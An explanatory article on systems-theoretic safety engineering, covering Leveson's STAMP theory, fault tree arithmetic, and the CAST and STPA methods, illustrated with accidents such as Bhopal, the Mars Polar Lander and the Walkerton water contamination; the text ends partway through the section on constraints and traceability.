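# Systems-theoretic safety and the regulation of high-risk complex technologies

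## What makes a technology high-risk and complex?

Systems-theoretic safety is an approach to preventing accidents in technologies such as aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft. It holds that accidents happen when the people, organisations and devices that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, often without any part breaking. Its main author is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose theory of accidents, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Pilots and plant operators share that control with company managers and the government agencies that license products, so the theory is as relevant to regulation as to engineering. Governments must now decide how far the same ideas apply to artificial intelligence.

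### Losses and hazards

A technology is high-risk because of the harm it can do and complex because of how its parts interact. These two properties are easy to confuse and need separate vocabularies.

The basic terms for describing harm are loss and hazard. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for STPA, a hazard analysis method based on STAMP, define a loss as any outcome unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as death, injury, pollution, a leaked secret or a failed space mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions around it. In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, and the wind carried it into a populated area nearby. The release was the hazard, and the loss was at least 2,000 deaths, according to conservative estimates cited in *Engineering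 a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011).

Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they can control only the hazards. Nobody at a chemical plant can control the wind, but the plant's designers can do a great deal to keep gas from escaping. Hazards can also occur without losses. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Charles Perrow on his theory of accidents, cites a US government count of 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. Each time, the other conditions for a catastrophe happened to be missing, so a record without deaths is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

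### Failures, interactions and slack

The familiar way for a machine to go wrong is component failure, in which a part does not do what its specification requires. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, for example, a discharge valve stuck open when it should have closed. Whether something counts as a failure depends on the specification. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, we would not say the brakes failed, since nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

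Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. A machine's weight, by contrast, is simply the sum of the weights of its parts. Leveson and Thomas use air traffic as an illustration. Even if every airline flew sound aircraft, the result might be chaos if each chose the schedule that suited it best and they all tried to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon. Safe separation is a property of the traffic as a whole, so an inspector could not establish it by examining each aircraft.

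Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators cannot fully foresee. A car rental company in Washington state once fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. In the far more dangerous case of Three Mile Island, Perrow counts four failures, each of which the operators could have handled easily on its own. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading (one indicator showed that a valve had been ordered closed, not whether it had closed). The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

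Surprises of this kind matter less when there is time to sort them out. A tightly coupled system allows little time, because a disturbance in one part quickly reaches others, with few chances to intervene. Perrow classes a dam as tightly coupled but not interactively complex. When part of it gives way, the engineers can understand what is happening but may still be unable to stop it. A university is the opposite. It is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, so someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled.

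Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow defines complexity and coupling vaguely and then assigns them to whole industries. He classes aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial aviation has a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which he rates low on both, has historically been very dangerous. In a footnote they quote, Perrow conceded that he may have inferred coupling partly from how often accidents occurred, which would make the scheme circular.

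It is better to judge particular designs, as Leveson and colleagues recommend. Air traffic control, for example, is loosely coupled because its designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited and controlled handovers, and because the system keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it does harm. Such slack often reduces efficiency, which is why engineers do not build everything this way. How much slack a dangerous technology should have is partly a decision for whoever pays for it.

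### Dividing the system into parts

The older way of judging safety is to divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the figures into one for the whole. Leveson and Thomas call this analytic decomposition and set out what must be true for it to work:

- Each part operates independently of the others.
- A part behaves the same when engineers examine it alone as it does in the assembled system.
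- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
- Analysts can examine the interactions two at a time and then combine the results.

They accept that all this was true, or close enough, for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build.

Decomposition treats an accident as a chain of events. The handbook's example is a pressurised tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, which weakens until the tank ruptures at a certain operating pressure. Fragments fly out and damage equipment or injure people. Prevention means breaking the chain somewhere. Engineers can coat the metal to keep moisture off it, make the walls thicker, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, or put up a mesh screen to catch fragments. Operators can lower the pressure as the tank ages. Leveson grants that this works well for a simple accident involving only physical failures. But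 a company short of money may decide not to lower the pressure, and the chain does not include that decision.

Fault tree analysis turns such chains into a diagram that can be used for calculation. The analyst starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it, joining faults with an OR gate where any one is enough and an AND gate where all must occur together. Engineers first used the method in 1961, on a missile launch control system.

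Failure modes and effects analysis works from the parts up to the system. The analyst takes each part in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and works out how each failure would affect the system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the method with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Ninety per cent of those failures are open circuits, which do no harm on their own because the other amplifier keeps working. A short circuit in either amplifier brings down the system, and the analysts cautiously assume that the remaining, miscellaneous faults do too. Counting every failure as fatal gives a system failure probability of 2 in 1,000, which falls to 2 in 10,000 when only short circuits and miscellaneous faults are counted.

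The arithmetic of a fault tree is easiest to see with two branches. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, works through a small protective system in which either of two valves can contain a hazard, so the valves defeat it only if both fail. That is an AND gate with two inputs. Each valve has a failure rate of 1.5 per million hours and undergoes a test once a year, which gives a probability of about 0.00655 that it is out of order at any given moment. For both at once:

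0.00655 × 0.00655 ≈ 0.000043, or about 1 in 23,000

Two rather ordinary valves have become a very good safeguard. But the multiplication is valid only if the valves fail independently, so that learning that one has stuck gives no reason to suspect the other. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the simpler product follows from it only when P(B given A) equals P(B). Suppose that one careless contractor services both valves, and that when the first has stuck there is a one in ten chance that the second has too. The probability of losing both is then 0.00655 × 0.1, or about 1 in 1,500. That is fifteen times worse, although neither valve taken alone has become any less reliable.

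### When the parts are not independent

At Bhopal, many safeguards were out of action at the same time, among them the refrigeration unit, the flare tower, the vent scrubber, the water spouts and some of the instruments. Leveson argues that this was not a coincidence, because common engineering and management decisions lay behind the outages. Multiplying their separate probabilities, which treats the outages as independent, makes the combination seem too unlikely to consider. The Space Shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986, had redundant O-ring seals, with a second in case the first failed, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues note that the backup had also done harm before the launch by persuading managers that the Shuttle would survive cold weather even if the primary seal did not hold.

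NASA's fault tree manual discusses common causes and human error at length, and an analyst who suspects a shared cause can add it to the tree as a separate event. But analysts cannot add a cause they have not thought of. Stamatelatos and colleagues themselves stress that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic.

Leveson describes an Air Force system with a primary relief valve and a backup. An extensive risk assessment had correctly put a low probability on both valves failing together. However, the designers had wired the indicator light to show that power had reached the primary valve, not that the valve had opened. One day the operator gave the command to open it and the light came on, but the valve stayed shut. The operator saw no need for the backup and did not use it, and there was an explosion. The wiring was a design error, and design errors can't sensibly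 be assigned a failure rate. If the analysts had noticed this one, they would have corrected the wiring rather than estimate its probability.

Software does not corrode or wear out. Failure probabilities depend on the assumption that failures are random events, and Leveson and Thomas argue that neither software nor human beings satisfy it.

### The Moscow landing of 2012

Leveson and Thomas use a Tupolev airliner's landing in Moscow in 2012 to show that an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft on the ground. They are dangerous in the air, so the design keeps them locked until switches in the landing gear detect the aircraft's weight. The touchdown was soft and a little late, there was a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and quickly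 applied high engine power. With the reversers still stowed, that power drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas ask which components failed, and imply that none did.

The official findings support only part of this story. The aircraft was a Tu-204 on a positioning flight with eight people aboard, five of whom died, according to Aviation Safety Network. The Interstate Aviation Committee (IAC) investigated the accident. Its report, *TU-204 RA-64047 29.12.2012* (2013), describes an approach up to 45 km/h too fast and a touchdown about 950 metres along a 3,060-metre runway, with a gust from the right and the weight on the left landing gear alone. Each switch needs a load of about 5.5 tonnes. The investigators found no failure in the switches. The spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft after landing) did not rise automatically, for the same reason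 that the reversers stayed locked, and the crew did not raise them by hand. Up to this point, the findings support the handbook's reading that the switches worked as designed and the aircraft could hardly brake as a result.

The acceleration has a different explanation. A further lock should have prevented the engines from speeding up while the levers were in reverse but the reversers had not deployed. AeroInside's *Red Wings T204 at Moscow on Dec 29th 2012* (2014), an English summary of the final report, says that it failed. In tests, pulling the thrust lever with a force of about 15 kg, when normal operation should take no more than 4 kg, deformed the linkage enough to undermine the lock. The captain had pulled the levers to maximum reverse in one motion, without the pause that the flight manual requires for checking that the reversers have opened. The aircraft, which had slowed to about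 200 km/h, sped up to 240 km/h. The two landing gear legs did not compress together until the aircraft reached the rough ground beyond the runway, where the spoilers and reversers deployed. It struck the side of a ravine at about 190 km/h.

The IAC therefore attributed the accident to the maladjusted actuators and reverser locks on both engines and to the crew's incorrect actions. A maladjusted lock that does not hold is a component failure, so the case is weaker evidence than the handbook suggests. The accident had mixed causes, since an interaction among working parts prevented braking and a defective part then made the situation much worse.

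### Reliable and safe

A complex system can fail even when its parts work as specified, as the Mars Polar Lander did in 1999. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down when sensors in the legs signalled a landing. Unfolding the legs during the descent also produced brief false signals. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software took the signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and thinks such accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex.

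Engineers define reliability as the probability that something will meet its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unacceptable losses. The lander was unsafe even though its parts were reliable. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe, as when a chemical plant turns out its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

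A system can also be unreliable but safe. On old railway signals, a weight pulled the arm to "stop" if the control cable broke. Similarly, pressure in the line holds air brakes off, so a broken line applies them. A railway with poor cables and leaky brake lines would run badly, but those faults would stop trains rather than make them collide. Operators who depart from the written procedure are also unreliable, yet Leveson notes that they have often prevented accidents by doing so. They tend to be praised when the departure works and punished when it doesn't.

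Sometimes an engineer has to choose between reliability and safety. Strengthening a pressurised tank makes it more reliable, because it will go longer between failures. But when it does burst, it will do so at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

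## How can an accident be a failure of control?

In Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when controls fail to enforce a safety constraint, which is a limit on behaviour that must hold if people are to avoid a hazard. At Bhopal, water must not touch the methyl isocyanate. The Mars Polar Lander must not hit the ground with more than a certain force, but nothing held back its speed over the last 40 metres of its descent. An investigator using STAMP has to explain that lack of control.

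Control here includes management, regulation, company culture and even self-interest, and a designer can sometimes enforce a constraint with no controller at all. In Leveson's example, a high-power electrical outlet sits behind a door. If the circuit runs through the door, opening the door cuts the power. A sensor could instead detect the open door and a controller could switch off the power, but this design has more parts and more ways to go wrong. Engineers often choose such active controls anyway because they weigh less, allow more flexible designs and work over long distances.

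This meaning of "control" is so broad that investigators can describe almost any accident as a failure of control. For example, Leveson writes that the O-rings on *Challenger* did not adequately control the release of hot gas, which is another way of saying that the seal leaked. The fact that STAMP fits an accident is therefore not evidence for the theory. STAMP is useful only if it leads investigators to causes they would otherwise have missed.

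### The feedback loop

Active control works through a feedback loop with four parts. In a home heating system, the thermostat is the controller, the heater's switch is the actuator, the room is the controlled process and a thermometer is the sensor. The thermostat compares the thermometer's reading with the set temperature and turns the heater on or off, and later readings show the effect.

Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that any controller must meet:

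- **Goal:** the controller has something to maintain. In STAMP, this is the safety constraint.
- **Action:** the controller can change the state of the process.
- **Model:** the controller has a model of the process, which covers how its variables should relate to each other, what their values are now and how they can change.
- **Observability:** the controller can find out the state of the process and so keep the model up to date.

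A process model is a controller's representation of the thing it controls, held as a mental picture by a person or as stored values in a computer. A thermostat needs only one or two values, while an air traffic controller needs a picture of a stretch of sky. Leveson argues that most accidents in which all the parts worked come from a mismatch between the process model and the actual process. In 1987, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring with the doors to the car deck open because he believed they were shut.

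Delays can cause a controller to act on outdated information about the process even when every reading is accurate. An actuator may respond late, the process may take time to change, and a sensor may take readings only at intervals.

### The Mars Polar Lander in the loop

In the Mars Polar Lander's final descent, the controller was the flight software, the actuators were twelve engines, the process was the falling spacecraft and the sensors were magnetic devices in its three legs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate the loss. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space* (2000) reconstructs what probably happened.

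The unfolding legs produced the false signals while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The software accepted any signal that lasted two consecutive readings, and ground tests showed that most of the false ones lasted long enough. The designers meant the software to ignore all such signals until the lander had descended to 40 metres, but it stored an early one. When the touchdown logic started at 40 metres, "landed" was already in memory, and the software shut down the engines.

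The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after an unpowered fall of 40 metres the speed at the surface would have been

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second. The software had the right goal and engines that could achieve it. But the sensors gave the same signal when a leg unfolded as when it touched the ground, so the software's process model wrongly showed that the spacecraft had landed. Shutting down the engines would have been the correct command if it had.

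The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation is an inference from tests. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, Casani (2000) called the evidence compelling but told Congress that no flight data confirmed it. The board Casani chaired also judged several other causes plausible, including a damaged heatshield and rough ground at the landing site.

It is also debatable whether every component worked. According to JPL, the software did not behave as its designers intended. However, NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) records that the written requirements left out the false signals and that the test plans did not call for checking their effect. Whether the software failed therefore depends on whether we judge it by the engineers' intentions or by what they wrote down.

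The traditional methods did better here than Leveson's criticism of them might suggest. After NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter ten weeks before the landing, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to check the lander's design. Their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, then described the software's design and testing to them, which left them with no concerns. The experts had identified the right danger but overestimated how well the software guarded against it.

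JPL traces the weak checking to money and staffing. The project had about half the budget of the previous Mars lander, Pathfinder. Much of the contractor's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, a few worked 80, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. Nobody tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration. To save money, the project also chose not to have the lander send radio data during its descent. The board found that decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the Mars programme, because the designers of later landers would get no clues from a crash.

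### From the legislature to the machine

The budget and the missing radio link were decisions by people, and STAMP places those people in feedback loops of their own. Leveson's control structure has two linked hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Each level imposes constraints on the level below and needs feedback about whether they are holding. Her general model, for a regulated industry in the United States, has these main links:

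| Link | What passes down | What passes up |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature to regulators, courts, insurers, unions and industry bodies | Legislation | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, news of accidents |
| Regulators and these other bodies to company management | Regulations, standards, certification, legal penalties, case law | Certification information, reports of changes and incidents, whistleblowing |
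| Development: company to project management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Status reports, risk assessments, incident reports |
| Development: project management to designers | Safety standards | Hazard analyses, progress reports |
| Development: designers to those who build and test | Safety constraints, test requirements | Test reports, review results |
| Operation: company to operations management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Operations reports |
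| Operation: operations management to operators | Work instructions | Problem reports, audit reports, requests for changes |
| Operation: operators to the physical process | Commands, often through a computer and actuators | Readings from sensors |

Information must also cross between the two hierarchies. An aircraft manufacturer controls the design but not how airlines fly the aircraft, so it has to tell them what it assumed about operating conditions, and they have to report back on how the aircraft performs. Such assumptions can become false when conditions change. The original hazard analysis for heart pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children, and the analysis no longer held.

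Everyone in the structure needs a process model, including people who never touch the machine. A refinery manager needs to know the state of the safety equipment and staff training, and whether people are following the safety rules. The head of the oil company needs a less detailed picture that covers every refinery.

In Leveson's view, safety requires a suitable distribution of responsibility, which does not always have to include a government regulator. She would rather leave most of the responsibility with company management, which has direct control over design and operation, but she thinks government has to step in where companies are unwilling or unable to carry it out.

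### How control breaks down

A flaw can lie anywhere in a loop, at any level. Leveson's classification covers the following:

- **Missing constraints:** nobody has identified the hazard, or nobody is responsible for controlling it.
- **Wrong instructions from above:** in 1994, US fighter pilots over northern Iraq had a list of aircraft types that they should contact on an older radio setting. The list left out the Army's Black Hawk helicopters, which could not receive the newer jam-resistant signals. The fighters shot two of them down.
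- **Unsafe procedures or algorithms:** these may be wrong from the start or become wrong when something else changes. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but used the same guidance software, and it was destroyed shortly after its first launch.
- **Wrong process models:** the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is an example.
- **Missing or misleading feedback:** before a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia, its crew were searching for a navigation point that was already behind them. The cockpit displays did not show points behind the aircraft.
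- **Commands without effect:** an actuator breaks, the power fails, or people ignore an instruction.
- **Delay:** standards can take years to change, for example, and may fall behind the technology.
- **Poor coordination:** several controllers share a process or control neighbouring ones, and their actions conflict or leave a gap.

Component failure belongs on this list, but an investigator who finds a broken actuator must also ask why the design, manufacture or maintenance allowed it to break and why the break caused harm.

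Coordination is the hardest of these problems to see from any one position. At a steelworks, a signal that told transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each expected the other to repair it. Leveson also cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of the technical incidents with material damage occurred where two groups worked on the same thing, although such areas were a small part of the whole.

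Leveson analyses a more expensive case, the loss of a Milstar military satellite, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*. Before the launch in April 1999, someone typed a constant into the rocket's flight software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The rocket lost control of its attitude and left the satellite in a useless orbit. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million. Several organisations had some part in checking the software. Each group assumed that another was testing it with the actual flight data, but none was. Signs of the error appeared during the countdown, but no one understood them.

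### Drift towards danger

A control structure that works today may not work in ten years. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher whose work Leveson builds on, thought that the conditions for a major accident usually develop through years of ordinary work. He pictured everyday practice within three boundaries: financial failure, a workload that staff cannot bear, and unsafe operation. Managers press for lower costs, and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move practice towards the safety boundary, and no opposing pressure is as steady.

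Rasmussen, in a passage that Leveson quotes, describes people adjusting their work in response to "the standing request to be more productive and less costly." Each adjustment may be reasonable given what the person making it can see. Leveson's *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) adds that a system can reach a high-risk state without anyone deciding to take it there. Safety measures can also lose their effect as people adapt to them. Rasmussen saw this repeatedly in nuclear power, where staff responded to local improvements in unpredicted ways that cancelled the benefit.

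Rasmussen also concluded that preventing the triggering error would very likely only postpone the accident, because some other error would set it off later. Nobody can rerun an accident to check this, but it is easy to believe in the case of Bhopal. Union Carbide and the Indian government blamed a worker who had cleaned a pipe improperly, yet so many safeguards were out of operation that another small mistake could have had the same result.

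### Walkerton, 2000

Leveson's most detailed example of drift in a public system is the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill, according to the official inquiry figures she cites.

Heavy rain between 8 and 12 May 2000 carried bacteria, including a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, from manure on a nearby farm into Well 5. The well was shallow, with thin soil over fractured rock. Operators add chlorine to kill bacteria and then measure how much remains in the water, because a low residual means that contamination is using up the chlorine. This measurement is less precise than a laboratory test but much faster. Frank Koebel, the foreman of the town's utilities commission, checked Well 5 between 13 and 15 May but did not measure the residual, although the rules required daily measurements.

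On 17 May, a laboratory told his brother Stan, the general manager, that it had found *E. coli* in the town's water. Stan Koebel flushed the system with extra chlorine but told health officials that the water was fine. He was hiding that he had run another well, Well 7, without chlorination, though that well turned out not to be the source. The local health unit did not tell residents to boil their water until 21 May, and only about half of them learned of the advice that day.

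Representatives of the provincial government argued at the inquiry that Stan Koebel and the commission were solely responsible. The inquiry rejected this. Leveson's analysis compares the control structure as designed with the one that existed in May 2000, and many of the feedback loops had gone or no longer worked:

- **Laboratory results:** until 1996, government laboratories tested the water and shared the results with the responsible agencies as well as the operator. The province then left testing to private laboratories without legally requiring them to report contamination to the authorities. The laboratory that Walkerton began using in May 2000 considered its results confidential and sent them only to the client.
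- **Provincial monitoring:** the province dropped *E. coli* from its own drinking water surveillance programme in 1996 and closed the programme the next year.
- **Inspection:** the environment ministry's budget fell by 42 per cent, and it laid off 900 of its 2,400 monitoring, testing, inspection and enforcement staff. A 1998 inspection of Walkerton found *E. coli* in treated water and too little chlorine, but the ministry never scheduled a follow-up.
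- **Outside review:** the government disbanded the committee that reviewed the ministry's standards, including those for water quality.

The effect on the health unit shows why a missing loop can be hard to notice. The unit had asked the environment ministry to keep passing on bad test results and had been assured that it would. When none arrived, its staff assumed the water was safe. That would have been a fair inference under the old arrangements, but after 1996 silence could equally mean that nobody was reporting. The local health inspector received the 1998 inspection report but filed it because he assumed the ministry would deal with the problems.

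Missing feedback only partly explains the accident, because some warnings reached the ministry. Between January and April 2000, the town's previous laboratory told the ministry five times about bacteria that suggested surface water was entering the supply. The ministry telephoned the commission, accepted the commission's assurance that it was fixing the problem, and did not tell the local medical officer of health. In terms of the four conditions, the ministry could observe the danger but did not act on it.

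The ministry also had no programme for applying the 1994 provincial guidelines to existing wells. Those guidelines called for continuous monitoring of chlorine in wells exposed to surface water, as Well 5 was. Leveson believes that automatic monitors and shut-off valves would have prevented the deaths and illness.

Much of this fits Rasmussen's account. The province was cutting costs and red tape, and nobody set out to make the water unsafe. Leveson stresses that handing tests to private laboratories reduced safety only because the province did not require them to report bad results to the authorities. But auditors, environmental groups and the ministry's own staff repeatedly warned the government of the danger. In 1997, senior officials wrote that the cuts had left the ministry open to lawsuits for negligence if an accident occurred. The government responded with a law that barred people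 from suing it over the minister's failure to apply environmental rules, which weakened one of the remaining controls on its conduct.

### Investigating without stopping at blame

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for investigating accidents in this way. Investigators set out the events, identify the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, and draw the control structure. They then work upwards from the physical process. For each controller, they record its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, its model of the process, the feedback it had and the circumstances in which it acted. Finally, they examine coordination between controllers and how the structure had changed over time.

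In its instructions for a student exercise in CAST, MIT OpenCourseWare advises describing the hazard as a state of the whole system, not as the behaviour of a pilot or a piece of software, so that the definition of the problem doesn't already point to a culprit. The accident need not centre on a machine. MIT PSAS, a research group that works on these methods, lists a thesis by Braden Brower that applies CAST to suicide and substance abuse among sailors during an aircraft carrier's overhaul.

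Investigators start from the assumption that what people did made sense to them at the time. The Black Hawk case shows why they need to recover the circumstances. The official report's chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to change to the required radio frequency, which makes them look partly to blame. But Leveson points out that their commander had exempted helicopters from that rule to address a different safety concern, so the pilots were following orders. The report's chain left out this exemption.

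At Walkerton, Stan Koebel knew how to run the pumps but not why chlorination mattered. The province had certified him based on his experience, without making him meet the new requirements. He and his staff often drank the untreated water, and residents complained about the taste of chlorine. False entries in the records and skipped measurements were common before he became manager, and some of the bad practices went back 20 years. Several environmental officers at the ministry's local office did not know that *E. coli* could kill. If the commission had replaced him, his successor would have had the same weak training and supervision.

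To many people this will sound like an excuse for Koebel, who misled health officials while people were falling ill and told his brother to alter a record to hide the lack of chlorination at Well 7. Leveson replies that blame is a legal or moral concept, not an engineering one. Engineers investigate to prevent the next loss and leave courts to decide who should answer for the last one. Using CAST does not rule out a prosecution. Police arrested both Koebel brothers in 2003, when the province had still not carried out most of the inquiry's recommendations.

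CAST can also extend responsibility to more people. An investigation that ended with the Koebels would have largely overlooked the elected commissioners, who read the 1998 inspection report and accepted Stan Koebel's word that he would fix the problems, and the ministers who ignored their own officials. Leveson's structure includes legal penalties among its controls, so an investigator can ask whether they work. Penalties may deter carelessness, but they also give people a reason to hide mistakes, and Stan Koebel withheld the laboratory results partly to hide his own mistakes.

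The objection still has some force. Leveson criticises investigators who trace the chain of events back only until they find someone suitable to blame, but a CAST analyst has to stop somewhere too. Her analysis of Walkerton ends with the provincial government and does not go on to the voters who elected it on a promise of less regulation. The assumption that actions made sense at the time also explains ignorance better than deceit. Koebel knew the record was false, though he may not have known the bacteria could kill.

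## How is a control structure searched for hazards?

CAST starts from an accident that has already happened. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same kind of control structure to look for accidents that haven't happened yet, ideally while engineers can still change the design cheaply. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard when a controller gives or withholds them in a certain context.
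4. Write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about.

Leveson and Thomas teach the method with the wheel brakes of an airliner. Pilots can brake by hand or set the autobrake in advance to apply the brakes after touchdown or when they abandon a takeoff. The example suits the method because a braking command that is essential on landing can cause an accident on takeoff.

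### Step 1: losses and hazards

The people with a stake in the system decide which losses the analysis should try to prevent. For the aircraft, these include loss of life or injury (L-1), loss of or damage to the aircraft (L-2) and loss of customer satisfaction (L-5). The hazard that matters most for the brakes is the fourth on the handbook's list, which gives the resulting losses in brackets:

H-4: An aircraft on the ground gets too near to something else [L-1, L-2, L-5]

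Leveson and Thomas rule out "brake failure", which beginners often list as a hazard, because it is a possible cause of the hazard. An analyst who starts from a broken part may overlook how working brakes can lead to the same result. "Aircraft in flight" is also unsuitable, since an aircraft has to fly to be useful. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, so that reviewers can see what is missing.

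Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. H-4, for example, becomes the requirement that an aircraft on the ground keep a safe distance from other objects. Some constraints cover what must happen if a hazard occurs. If two aircraft come too close in flight, for instance, something must detect this and prevent a collision. This constraint does not specify a particular collision avoidance system, because naming one so early might rule out a better solution.

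H-4 is too broad to guide the design of a brake, so the analysts ask what someone has to control to prevent it. The answer is deceleration, acceleration and steering, which yield ten narrower hazards. Two of them pull in opposite directions:

- **H-4.1:** The aircraft slows down too little after landing, after an abandoned takeoff or while taxiing.
- **H-4.3:** The aircraft slows down during a takeoff when it has already passed V1, the point beyond which stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

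The first leads to a constraint that the aircraft must slow down at a minimum rate within a certain number of seconds of landing or abandoning a takeoff. The handbook lists both numbers as "TBD" (to be determined). Engineers can use STPA to identify that they need a limit, but they have to find its value through calculations and tests.

### Step 2: the control structure

In the brake example, the flight crew is at the top, a computer called the brake system control unit is below them, and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. The crew can bypass the computer and brake manually. Analysts start with a rough diagram and add detail, for instance by dividing the computer into an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller.

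Each controller receives responsibilities, from which the analysts work out what it must know and what feedback could tell it. For the computer, the handbook gives these:

| Responsibility | What the process model must contain | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when the crew ask | Whether the crew are asking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | Whether the aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, motion sensors |
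| Brake automatically on landing or abandoned takeoff | Whether the aircraft has landed or the crew have abandoned takeoff | Weight on the wheels, throttle position |

The crew must monitor the braking and take over if the computer malfunctions. They can take over only if they know about the malfunction, so the design needs a fault indication.

Sometimes a flaw is visible in the diagram alone. A controller may lack feedback it needs or receive feedback it cannot act on. Two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same device, with no way to resolve the conflict. However, an arrow on the diagram means only that someone can send a command or a reading. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not imply the command will be obeyed or the reading will be accurate.

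The analysis can begin with a single controller, one control action and one process, long before a detailed design exists. The handbook cites a 1984 report by Frola and Miller for the claim that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions are made at the concept stage. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) cites the same report but gives 70 to 80 per cent. The exact figure is evidently uncertain, though few engineers would dispute that late changes cost more.

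### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analysts now take each command in turn and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. This is the handbook's row for the autobrake's command to brake, slightly shortened:

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong timing or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Autobrake is armed but does not brake during the landing roll [H-4.1] | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff [H-4.3, H-4.6]; brakes too weakly during the landing roll [H-4.1]; brakes unevenly during the landing roll [H-4.1, H-4.2] | Autobrake brakes too late after touchdown [H-4.1] | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed [H-4.1] |

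The landing roll is the run along the runway after touchdown. H-4.2 is uneven deceleration that turns the aircraft towards other objects, and H-4.6 is too little acceleration during takeoff.

The last column applies only to commands that have a duration. If the autobrake used separate "start" and "stop" commands, that column would be empty, and the same problem would appear as a "stop" command given too early. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. This makes sense because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But an analyst can still miss entries that belong in the columns.

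Every entry must state its context, because an action such as braking is dangerous only in some situations. The context must be the actual state of the aircraft, not the state the computer has inferred. For example, "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a proper entry, but "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly detects a landing" is not, because it includes one possible cause and may distract the analyst from others.

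An entry stays in the table even if it would often do no harm. Pilots might notice the brakes coming on early in a takeoff, switch off the computer and carry on safely, but they might also notice too late. STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst cannot delete the entry because the pilots will probably cope or because the aircraft has a backup braking system. Nobody would want the autobrake to behave this way even with a perfect backup.

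### Constraints and traceability

Analysts invert each unsafe control action, as before, to get a constraint on the controller. The autobrake must brake during the landing roll when armed and must not brake during a normal takeoff. It must start within a set time of touchdown and must not stop before the aircraft has slowed to a set speed. These constraints are specific enough for a software engineer to work from, unlike "the brakes must be safe".

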